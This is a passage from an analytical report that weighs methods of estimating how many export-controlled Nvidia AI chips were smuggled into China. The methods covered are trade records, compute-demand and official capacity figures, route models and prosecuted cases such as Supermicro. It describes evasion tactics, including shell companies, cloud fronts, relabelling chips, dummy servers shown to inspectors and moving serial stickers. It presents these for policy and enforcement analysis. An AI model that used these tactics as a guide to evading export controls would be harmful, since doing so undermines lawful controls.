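### Following single shipments

Records of individual shipments can sometimes identify a particular smuggler, which national totals cannot. These records often name the sender and recipient and describe the goods. An investigator can search them for a product name such as "H100" and then look up who owns the companies.

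All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used this approach to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth a total of $642,060, destined for two Chinese companies. On one route, a Vietnamese firm linked to a Chinese electronics company sent batches of 8 and 16 A100s to a company in Hong Kong.

C4ADS has done the largest search of this kind. In earlier work with the New York Times, it found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan. Trade records indicated that the company had also exported similar hardware. Matching descriptions make diversion likely, but only serial numbers could prove that the company exported the same machines it imported.

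*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) reports 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one eight-chip server. At $31,000 per chip, all 50 shipments would contain about 430 chips, or roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025.

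C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so it would have missed a server described as "computer equipment" or labelled as electric components. Its search of Chinese government records, which turned up the university purchases, covered only about six months. C4ADS also argues that because some cases appear in public records, there must be more that do not.

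These are good reasons to think the count is too low, but they don't show by how much. The shipments are also an unusual sample, because a trader who writes "H100" on a customs form is either careless or unworried, and someone moving thousands of chips has more reason to be careful. Scaling up the 430 chips to estimate the total would therefore require guessing how often smugglers describe their goods honestly, and the shipments provide no basis for that guess. The shipments are more useful for showing which routes and companies smugglers use.

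### Adding up the world's imports

Customs data can also help estimate how many AI chips each country has. In October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced a database of AI chip imports that combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. The production data covers chips that never cross a border, such as Huawei chips made and sold in China. According to the database's estimates, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

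These estimates count chips by location, whereas Epoch AI's data counts them by owner, so a server that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia should count towards Malaysia. But if a chip enters China falsely labelled as an electric component, a method based on customs records will tend to count it in the last country that recorded it correctly.

China's share is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier work. If China also had about 10% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it had about 2 million. In Epoch AI's smuggling study, the central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is roughly a third of China's computing power, which implies nearly the same total.

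The agreement only weakly supports the smuggling estimate, because a national total does not show which chips arrived illegally. Rounding also makes the comparison imprecise, since a share of "about 10%" could mean anything from 9.5% to 10.5%. That range spans 200,000 H100e, nearly a third of the central estimate of everything smuggled.

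## What does China's demand for computing and cloud services imply?

An analyst can estimate smuggling from the work Chinese companies do with AI chips, rather than by tracing the chips through factories and ports. Training AI models and answering users' requests takes a certain amount of computing power, so China must have access to at least that much. The analyst estimates this total, then subtracts the computing power of the chips China imported lawfully, made itself or rents abroad. In theory, the remainder comes from smuggled chips.

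### From workloads to chips

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), Nick Corvino used demand to estimate China's compute at about 2.8 million H100e. Corvino first estimated that inference, which means running finished models for users, keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.

The largest part of this is 50,000 H100e for businesses that connect AI models to their own software. Corvino based that figure on American data. OpenAI had disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year, and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.) That makes at least 290 trillion tokens a year, which would take about 41,000 H100e if each H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. Corvino added guesses for OpenAI's competitors and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much as American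 ones. Other parts, such as the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses, have even less evidence behind them.

Corvino assumed that inference chips work 55% of the time, so China would need about 431,000 H100e to keep 237,000 running.

For training, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, and added 50% because Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate how much computing they use. Corvino then guessed how much training all of China's laboratories do in a year, which came to 298 million H100e-hours. A chip that trains models for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e. Including inference, the total is about 558,000 H100e.

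Corvino assumed that only 20% of China's chips are in use, because many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. The last step therefore divides 558,000 by 20%, which gives 2.8 million chips. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, and assuming 10% would give 5.6 million.

Dividing 558,000 by 20% seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips working at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Only about 271,000 would be working on average, 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published 2.8 million. The published figure would be right only if less than 10% of China's chips were working at a given moment.

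The conversion from tokens to chips is also very uncertain. China's daily token use reached 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to officials cited by the Fujian provincial government (2026). A ChinaTalk reader calculated that, at Corvino's rate for business users, 140 trillion tokens a day would take 7.3 million H100e. That is about 30 times Corvino's estimate for all inference.

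The most likely explanation is that most tokens take much less computing to process. Small models need less computing than large ones, and reading a long prompt takes less per token than writing an answer. In Corvino's own figures, 300 million casual users, each using about 1,000 tokens a day, need only 1,000 H100e, which implies about 16 times as many tokens per H100e as for businesses. Official token counts also grew about a hundredfold during 2025, and nobody thinks the number of chips grew that much.

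### Adding up the supply

Aqib Zakaria's estimate, which ChinaTalk published the day before Corvino's, adds up the computing power China could have obtained from each source:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
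| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria was most confident about lawful imports, because the companies that sell to China publish their accounts. About 1.5 million H20s provide nearly half of the lawfully imported computing power. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the computing power from Chinese-made chips. The range for Chinese-made chips is wide, partly because analysts disagree on how many H100s match the computing power of one Huawei chip. Zakaria estimated smuggling by combining the CNAS estimate for 2024 with his own simulation for 2025.

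Zakaria's range for the total is too wide, because its ends match the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors are independent, a 90% range would be roughly 2.3 to 4 million.

The two analysts compared results only after they had finished, and the results matched within a few percent. Zakaria thought this meant their estimates may be roughly right, while Corvino pointed out that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. Corvino is probably closer to the truth, because changing one assumption moves the demand-side total from 1.9 million to 5.6 million, so such a close match is mostly luck.

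Zakaria's and Corvino's estimates may not cover the same thing. Zakaria's total includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. Corvino described the 2.8 million as China's stock of chips, and scaled it up using the share of purchased chips that are in use. If Corvino's figure covers only chips that China owns, it should be compared with Zakaria's 1.8 million for everything except remote access, which it exceeds by more than 50%.

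Even an accurate total would not show how many chips were smuggled. If Chinese companies rented 400,000 H100e more than Zakaria thought and smuggled 400,000 fewer, his total would be the same, but the smuggled amount would be about 50,000 instead of 452,000.

### How much China rents

Zakaria called remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". He estimated the size of known projects, the most important being a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. He then multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals. He asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, but none would tell him.

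Some individual deals are public. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimates the total at between about 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from press reports and company statements about Chinese customers. About 18 deals the size of Tencent's would add up to that figure.

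The upper figure is an estimate of all the computing power available to rent. King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips sold to China or to companies that do not offer cloud services, which left about 16 million. King then subtracted what American AI laboratories use, which left 11 million, and lowered the estimate to 9 million after examining the smaller owners more closely. China could rent that much only if nobody else rented anything, so King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

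The practical uncertainty is therefore much smaller than the factor of 13 between King's two bounds, but still too large to estimate smuggling by subtraction. Zakaria's range for remote access alone spans 1.2 million H100e, nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled through 2025.

### What the subtraction leaves

The table below shows how many H100e smuggling would have to account for under different assumptions. Each figure is one of Corvino's three totals minus Zakaria's central estimates for lawful imports and Chinese-made chips (about 1.36 million combined) and one of three values for remote access.

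| Total computing power | Remote access of 600,000 | Remote access of 1.03 million | Remote access of 1.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | −100,000 | −530,000 | −1.3 million |
| 2.8 million | 830,000 | 400,000 | −370,000 |
| 5.6 million | 3.6 million | 3.2 million | 2.4 million |

The nine results vary widely. Four are negative, and three are at least 3.6 times Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000. The middle cell, 400,000, looks close to other estimates of smuggling, but using King's upper bound for remote access with the middle total would give minus 7.6 million.

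A negative result means at least one of the inputs is wrong. It does not show that smuggling was low, since the same result would appear if China had smuggled a million H100e and the analyst had underestimated demand.

Production figures make the highest results implausible, since 3.6 million smuggled H100e would be about 90% of the Nvidia chips not held by the largest known owners. The demand estimates are therefore evidence against Corvino's 5.6 million, but they add little about smuggling to what production data already showed.

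Applying the method only to training, which needs the best chips, does little to improve the estimate of smuggling. Corvino estimates training demand at 128,000 H100e. China lawfully bought about 116,000 H800s in 2023, which could have met nearly all of that demand whether or not laboratories also used smuggled Blackwells.

### Testing the official figure

In April 2026, *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu 2026) reported the Chinese government's own total for the country's AI computing capacity, which was 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. In a comment on Zakaria's article, a reader asked whether this figure changed Zakaria's estimate.

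The answer depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Chips calculate faster at lower precision, and Liu's report did not give the precision. The next table converts the official figure into H100e at three precisions, then subtracts 1.36 million for lawful imports and Chinese-made chips. The table leaves out remote access because the official figure covers computing capacity in China.

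| Precision | Speed of one H100 (petaflops) | Official total (H100e) | Left for smuggling (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.98 | 800,000 | −560,000 |
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 1.6 million | 240,000 |
| 32-bit | 0.067 | 24 million | 22 million |

The 32-bit result is impossible because it exceeds the world's total stock of AI chips. It was still reasonable to check 32-bit, because the previous year's official report, the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gave China's overall computing power at that precision.

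The agency's next annual report specified 16-bit precision, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in June 2026 (Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*). The official total is therefore about 1.6 million H100e, a little below Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips in China.

That would leave about 240,000 H100e for smuggling. At the ends of Zakaria's ranges for the other two sources, the remainder could be as low as minus 60,000 or as high as 650,000. This range is much narrower than the workload method's, mainly because the analyst does not have to guess how much computing China rents abroad.

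This result depends on the official figure, and there are reasons to doubt that figure. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which a chip can skip some of the zeros. If data centres generally reported these higher speeds, the 1.6 million would fall to about 800,000. In late 2025, China's national monitoring system could observe only 857,000 petaflops, a little over half of the official total (Gao, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had forecast about 1.04 million petaflops for 2025 (Gu, 2025).

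The official series also rises surprisingly fast. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025), from a state research institute, put capacity at 788,000 petaflops in June 2025, also at 16-bit precision. Capacity would then have doubled over the next six months, adding about 810,000 H100e, almost as much as Zakaria's estimate for all the AI chips China had ever made. Some of the increase could be smuggled chips, but data centres may also have switched on chips they bought earlier, or officials may have started counting more facilities. By June 2026 capacity had reached 2.185 million petaflops (Xinhua (2026)), or about 2.2 million H100e.

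It is also unclear how many owners of smuggled chips report them. If most do not, the official total omits most smuggled chips, and the 240,000 reflects errors in the other figures.

Computing capacity can also be measured by the electricity it needs. More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. CoreWeave had about 1.44 kilowatts of data centre capacity per chip at the end of 2024. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would support about a million chips, more than double Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025. But the two figures are comparable only if SemiAnalysis excludes the H20s that China imported lawfully and the H200s licensed in 2026. Its figure may also include chips smuggled in 2026.

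### What prices show about scarcity

Prices can show whether Chinese buyers want more chips than they can lawfully get. In mid-2025, sellers inside China charged nearly $42,000 per chip, roughly 35% more than the price in the Supermicro case, although the mix of chips may have differed. Buyers would not pay such a premium if they could get the same chips at the normal price.

An analyst cannot tell from the price premium alone whether more or fewer smuggled chips are arriving. The price rises when customs officers catch more smugglers, which reduces the number of chips that arrive, but it also rises when Chinese laboratories want twice as many chips, which increases the number.

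A small premium could mean that smuggling is cheap and easy, so competition between sellers keeps prices down. It could also mean that many buyers are content to rent chips abroad and few bother with smuggled ones.

Rental prices could help separate these explanations, but the public figures are hard to use. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 per B200, which is about $3 an hour if the contract lasts three years or $1.80 if it lasts five. The rent also covers the building, electricity and staff, which the buyer of a smuggled chip has to provide.

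Some buyers would pay extra for a chip in China no matter how cheap renting became. Zakaria thought the delay in sending data to distant data centres probably ruled out large-scale training on rented chips. A reader disagreed and argued Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably the bigger obstacle. Either problem would give some companies a reason to smuggle chips.

Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to Chinese AI companies in spring 2026, concluded that computing shortages were holding them back. Moonshot, one of those companies, raised the price of access to its newest model by 58% in April, according to a reader comment on ChinaTalk. The price increase is weaker evidence of a shortage, because a company can also charge more for a better model.

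These shortages are hard to reconcile with Corvino's assumption that 80% of China's chips are not in use. Companies short of computing power should be using more of the chips they have. At 30% utilisation instead of 20%, Corvino's total drops to 1.9 million, and the remainder attributed to smuggling becomes negative at Zakaria's central values. The shortages give companies a stronger motive to smuggle, but they also suggest that fewer smuggled chips have arrived.

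Part of the answer may be that the idle chips are not the kind that laboratories need. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains that two countries with the same total in H100e can differ greatly in what they can train, because weaker chips have slower memory and lose more time exchanging data. A laboratory could be short of Blackwells while older chips sit unused in a local government's data centre. Demand for smuggled Blackwells could therefore be high even if China had plenty of computing power overall.

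### If renting becomes harder

Until November 2026, renting computing was often easier for companies that could not import chips, and Tang and Tran called it "a path of least resistance". The new American rule is meant to end that option by aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount of computing must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

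If Chinese companies lost all of the roughly 1 million H100e in Zakaria's central estimate and replaced a tenth of it with smuggled chips within a year, they would need about 100,000 H100e. That would raise smuggling by about a fifth from Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, which is about 480,000 H100e. Replacing half would more than double it. Nobody knows what share they would replace, and smugglers may not be able to find that many chips.

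Companies can also buy more Huawei chips or try to get licensed H200s. They might also spread their rentals over several small data centres, since the limit applies to each data centre separately unless the operator has linked them to work as one. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run finished models abroad. That would raise demand inside China for the most powerful chips, which are the ones most worth smuggling.

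The rule's new licence requirements for countries such as Malaysia also make chips harder for smugglers to obtain, because fewer servers arrive there to be diverted. Nvidia has reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled.

Servers already in the region are a greater concern. A Malaysian data centre that loses its Chinese customers may be left with thousands of idle chips that those customers still want, close to established smuggling routes. The rule requires a licence to move the chips, but smugglers ignored the same requirement in earlier rules. Gray-market prices in China would probably rise if demand shifted to smuggled chips, but they would also rise if the new licences cut off the smugglers' supply, so a price rise alone would not be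 clear evidence of more smuggling.

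## How do analysts build a number from possible smuggling routes?

Analysts can also imagine a smuggling operation that could succeed and estimate the size of each part. For example, they might multiply the number of front companies by the number of chips each one buys in a year, and then by the share sent on to China, to get a yearly total. This method needs no data on chips already smuggled, which was a great advantage in 2023, when there was hardly any.

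Grunewald and Aird used this method to estimate how many chips smugglers could bring into China in 2025. They assumed a large-scale attempt by China-linked actors and no new American countermeasures. They defined China-linked actors as people or groups with ties to the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, including groups that the state only tacitly endorsed. They also assumed that the operation was running by 1 January 2025, that the 2023 chip shortage had eased, and that US enforcement agencies had about the same resources as before.

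The authors acknowledge that most of these assumptions push the estimate above what they expected. They defend the enforcement assumption in particular. If they had lowered the estimate because governments would probably act, the lower estimate would have looked like a reason not to act.

### Many shell companies

In one route, smugglers set up shell companies, which exist only on paper, in ten Asian markets from Saudi Arabia to Taiwan. Each company poses as, say, an AI start-up or a trading firm and orders a small batch of chips from an official Nvidia distributor. The smugglers then relabel the chips as uncontrolled products and export them to China.

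| Input | Central value | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia distributors in the ten markets | 21 | None given | Count from Nvidia's website |
| Share of distributors supplying shell companies at any time | 60% | None given | Guess |
| Growth in distributors by 2025 | 1.7 times | 1 to 3 times | Guess, prompted by Nvidia's rising revenue |
| Shell companies per distributor | 3 | 0.3 to 35 | Guess |
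| Chips per shell company per year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | Impression that distributors stock few chips |
| Chips lost on the way | 2% | 0.1% to 12% | Guess, informed by a rule of thumb about container inspections |

Multiplying the central values gives about 6,300 chips a year, but Grunewald and Aird published a median of 1,500, with a 95% interval from 10 to 190,000.

Rounding cannot explain the difference. If the inputs are lognormal and independent, a simulation should give a median of about 6,900 and an interval from roughly 240 to 200,000. The top of that interval fits the published one, but the published median and bottom are far lower. Something in the simulation apparently pulls down the low and middle results, and none of the inputs described would do that. The discrepancy also affects the chance of smuggling more than 25,000 chips, which is published as 13%, while the inputs in the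 table imply about 23%.

### A few cloud companies

In the other route, smugglers run a few real cloud companies as fronts. Each front rents space in a data centre and sells a little computing to genuine customers. It orders servers in bulk from Nvidia or a server manufacturer, keeps some and sends the rest to China.

| Input | Central value | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud fronts operating at any time | 2 | 0.4 to 14 | Guess about how many could escape notice |
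| Chips bought per front per year | 8,000 | 1,000 to 60,000 | Judgement based on known orders |
| Share sent to China | 80% | 40% to 99% | Guess |
| Chips lost on the way | 2% | 0.1% to 12% | Same as for shell companies |

These central values multiply to about 12,500 chips, while the published median is 14,000. Rounding explains the difference here. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the first two intervals are closer to 2.4 fronts and 7,700 chips, which gives about 14,300. The inputs are also consistent with the published 95% interval of 900 to 210,000 chips and the published 33% chance of more than 25,000 chips.

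The analysts thought that more than about ten fronts would attract too much scrutiny. For instance, a customer who had tried two fronts run by the same people could notice if both used the same software. They also pointed out that Amazon would rent any customer clusters of about 4,000 A100s with little vetting, and that ByteDance had ordered around 100,000 chips. A cloud company buying 8,000 would therefore not look strange, but a front would want to stay well below 100,000 to keep out of the news. It would also have to keep some of its chips, because low electricity use and a lack of repair requests at its data centre would look suspicious.

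The number of distributors is the only figure in either route that comes from a count. Known orders partly support the figure of 8,000 chips per front, but the range around it is a judgement.

Some inputs also affect the total far more than others. Raising the loss rate from the bottom of its range to the top would cut the total by only about an eighth, while the range for shell companies per distributor spans a factor of more than 100. In this model, then, buying the chips is much harder than moving them. Grunewald and Aird thought customs officers in the region would often fail to tell a controlled chip from an uncontrolled one, and that Chinese border guards would not obstruct an operation the state supported. The cargo is also small. By their figures, an Airbus A380 could lift about 550 eight-chip servers, so four flights could carry 14,000 chips.

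### From two routes to one estimate

The two routes do not cover everything smugglers could do. They could use both at once, choose a different plan, or buy chips from one of Nvidia's competitors. Grunewald and Aird therefore settled on an overall 95% interval by judgement, from 150 to 200,000 chips. Their other two headline results, a median of 5,500 and a 20% chance of more than 25,000, are simply what a lognormal curve with that interval gives. (They chose 25,000 because OpenAI reportedly used about that many A100s to train its GPT-4 model.)

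The choice of interval made a big difference. If smugglers used both routes and the two totals were independent, the published results would imply a median of a little over 20,000 chips, about four times the authors' overall figure. The authors had good reasons to go lower. They did not know which route smugglers would prefer, since cloud fronts bring in more chips but need more planning and more upfront money. They also made a deduction for practical difficulty, but had no evidence for how large it should be.

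Nearly three weeks later, Grunewald and Tim Fist published a shorter paper based on the same work, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). It estimates that China-linked actors could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried, with simulated results ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. In their 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist restated the result as a 50% chance of more than 12,500 smuggled chips in 2024.

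That is more than twice the 5,500 in the earlier report, even though it applies to a year when there would be fewer chips to divert. Little new evidence about smuggling can have appeared in three weeks, so the authors probably weighted the routes differently or deducted less for practical difficulty. They advised readers to take the numbers mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible", which is about as much as anyone can conclude from a model built from guesses.

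In their 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist repeated the cloud route estimate for smuggling in 2024. They counted roughly ten cloud providers in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, and assumed that at most a quarter were smuggling, which gave a range of one to ten fronts. Each front would order between 10,000 and 100,000 chips and divert 40% to 99% of them. At the midpoints of the first two ranges on a logarithmic scale, and with 80% of the chips diverted, the total is about 80,000 chips, nearly six times the 2023 result. Most of the increase comes from larger orders, because they raised the smallest order they considered plausible from 1,000 chips to 10,000.

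They gave a 75% chance that shell companies were the only major route in 2024, a 20% chance that smugglers used both shell companies and this route, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. Their median of 140,000 chips for 2024 therefore depends mostly on their estimate for shell companies, for which they could now use press reports and other evidence about sellers in China.

The 20% may have been too low. Epoch AI finds that evidence of large-scale diversion by cloud companies has accumulated, and cites Bloomberg's reporting of a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips at Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. In the 2023 model, a typical front diverts about 6,400 chips a year. If Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, that one company diverted several times as many, though perhaps over more than one year.

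### How many orders can local demand hide?

The route method is better than the others at showing what limits a smuggler's capacity. In the 2023 model, the main limit is how many chips a company can order without raising suspicion. If tiny companies in Laos suddenly ordered large numbers of H100s, Nvidia would probably ask questions. Similar orders from a country with many data centres and AI companies would attract less attention.

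Grunewald and Aird had no figures for AI chip imports by country, so they judged normal demand from electronics imports, private investment in AI, and the numbers of data centres and chip distributors. Saudi Arabia, for example, had recently ordered at least 3,000 H100s. Indonesia had at least 59 data centres that rented out space, Thailand 24 and Vietnam 19, so a front company would not need to build its own.

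If this reasoning is right, smuggling capacity grows with the legal market, because each new cloud company in Malaysia makes the next large order from there look more ordinary. This is why the authors expected both routes to bring in more chips every year after 2025, and why the 2025 version of the cloud route has larger orders.

Licensing requirements can reduce this capacity. In the 2023 model, buyers in most of the ten markets are assumed to need no American licence. When the authors learned that the United States planned to require licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, they estimated that this would reduce smuggling through shell companies by about 10%, which matches the two countries' share of the distributors (two out of 21).

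The November 2026 rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which had nine of the 21. By the same reasoning, it would reduce smuggling through shell companies by about 43%. The real reduction could be smaller, because smugglers can move to other countries and the rule exempts American-owned buyers. It could also be larger, because the four countries probably have more than their share of the region's data centres, and therefore of the large orders that would seem plausible.

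### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption about supply was that the chip shortage would end. Grunewald and Aird expected Nvidia to expand production and new competitors to enter the market, but they also warned that demand might keep growing just as fast. In a shortage, smugglers may need more than money and a convincing website to get chips. Nvidia decides which customers get chips and when, even for orders placed with a server manufacturer, and Grunewald and Aird believed that it favours buyers likely to become long-term customers. An unknown new cloud company could therefore wait a long time. The model doesn't account for this, so it will overestimate what smugglers can buy when chips are scarce.

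Other omissions make the estimate too low. The model mostly assumes smugglers buy chips in one country and send them straight to China. They could instead buy chips in Europe, move them legally to Southeast Asia and smuggle them from there, which would give them access to many more distributors. The authors say they tried to allow for this in their overall interval but did not think about it deeply. They also left out front companies inside the United States, because American customs officers seemed more likely to catch those shipments.

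*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies 11 tactics across four stages, from buying the chips to shipping them through other countries. According to the study, people underestimate smuggling because they overlook how many tactics exist and how smugglers can combine them. Having more options should raise capacity, since smugglers can pick whichever works best, but a plan is more likely to fail if it needs several tactics to succeed in turn. If each of four stages works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works about 41% of the time.

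A model that begins with a successful operation can easily miss such failures. Grunewald and Fist expected their own estimates to understate the difficulties, because they had looked for ways large-scale smuggling could succeed, not ways it could fail. For example, one reviewer of their 2023 report suggested that smugglers might struggle to find competent managers willing to run an illegal cloud business. Grunewald and Fist doubted that this would matter much and made no allowance for it.

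The simulation also appears to treat the inputs as independent, although one event could affect several of them. If American investigators exposed a shell company in Singapore and warned every distributor in the region, many shell companies could lose their suppliers in the same month. A successful trick could also spread quickly from one group of smugglers to another. Both possibilities make very low and very high totals more likely than they would be if the inputs were independent.

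### Whether anyone tries

The 20% chance of more than 25,000 chips assumes that China-linked actors aim for large volumes, so a forecast also needs the chance that they will. In an invented example, if that chance is 30% and smuggling on this scale would not happen otherwise, the forecast is 30% of 20%, or 6%. Grunewald and Aird did not give this probability, but they named seven things that would affect how much smuggling took place.

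The authors gave most weight to the gap in quality between the chips China could buy legally and the best chips elsewhere, and to how much Chinese buyers were willing to spend. In 2023 the gap was small because the A800 and H800 were legal and nearly as good as the banned versions. Partly for that reason, the authors expected only hundreds of chips to be smuggled that year, with a 95% interval from 25 to 5,000. They guessed that almost none would be smuggled if Nvidia could supply enough A800s and H800s.

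The ban on both chips came in October 2023, less than two weeks after they published. By mid-2025, according to Grunewald and Fist, the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training AI models as the best chip China could legally import. The H200 licences of 2026 should have narrowed the gap, but only while Nvidia was shipping the chips.

The quantity of legal chips matters as well as their quality, since a company that cannot get enough of them may turn to smuggled chips even if those are no better. CNAS adds that the world's stock of controlled chips was growing quickly, which gives smugglers more chances to divert some.

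Cost was unlikely to deter smugglers. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smuggling through cloud fronts would add only about $580 per chip, less than 2% of the $35,000 they assumed for an H100. Shell companies would add about $4,700, or 14%. These figures cover only the smugglers' expenses, so buyers would pay more if the smugglers took a profit. Grunewald and Aird were less sure about non-financial deterrents. For instance, proof of state-backed smuggling could damage China's relations with other countries. They noted, however, that smuggling into Russia did not seem to have harmed Russia's reputation much further.

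Enforcement is another of the seven. The authors thought that if smuggling passed 25,000 chips a year, BIS had perhaps a 70% chance of suspecting it within a year. The agency would then need time to investigate, so an operation could run at full size for a year or more before anyone stopped it. The last, politics inside the Chinese party and state, could increase or reduce smuggling, and they did not try to analyse it.

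By 2025, Grunewald and Fist had concluded that "a concerted smuggling effort is indeed underway". But much of the press reporting they relied on was about brokers and resellers, and in 2023 CNAS had attributed smuggling more to independent entrepreneurs than to state-backed networks. Hundreds of traders working separately for profit could bring in as many chips as a planned operation. So it is hard to tell whether the condition in the 2023 estimate was ever met, even if as many chips were smuggled as the model allowed.

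## What do indictments, seizures and press investigations add up to?

By 2026, prosecutors and journalists had exposed enough smuggling operations for analysts to base estimates on known cases. An analyst adds up the chips in those cases, lowers the total because some allegations are false and some chips never arrived, and divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that appears in an indictment, a seizure or a press investigation. For example, if known cases involve 100,000 chips, 80% of them reached China and the detection rate is 25%, the estimate is 320,000 smuggled chips.

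Epoch AI used this method for half of its April 2026 study, the half it calls diversion. (The other half starts from sellers inside China.) It found 12 cases from 2024 and 2025:

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William" | 2,400 | 2,400 |
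| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |
| A merchant in Shenzhen | 60 | 19 |
| A college student | 6 | 2 |
| Published total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The rows do not add up exactly to the published totals because several counts are rounded. The evidence also varies in strength. The Hao Global figure comes from a plea deal, while "William" is a broker who described his business to reporters.

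The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of the computing power, and the other ten cases make up the rest. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how many chips those two companies' customers and managers really sent to China.

### Supermicro

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro: co-founder Wally Liaw, Taiwan-based sales manager Steven Chang, and contractor Willy Sun. They allegedly began conspiring in about October 2023 to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A company in Southeast Asia bought the servers, and brokers sent them on.

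The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the Southeast Asian company bought, some of which may never have reached China. Prosecutors specify only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025. At the average price in the case, that is about 16,000 chips, a fifth of the number in the table. But prosecutors also allege that the company had no room for all the servers it was buying and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived.

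Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many chips reached China. Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and Liaw is due in court in May 2027, so better figures may come out then.

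The case also shows how little an inspection can prove. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. If so, at eight chips per server, the team recorded nearly 17,000 missing chips as present. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in 2025 that other smugglers have copied serial numbers for the same purpose.

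### Megaspeed

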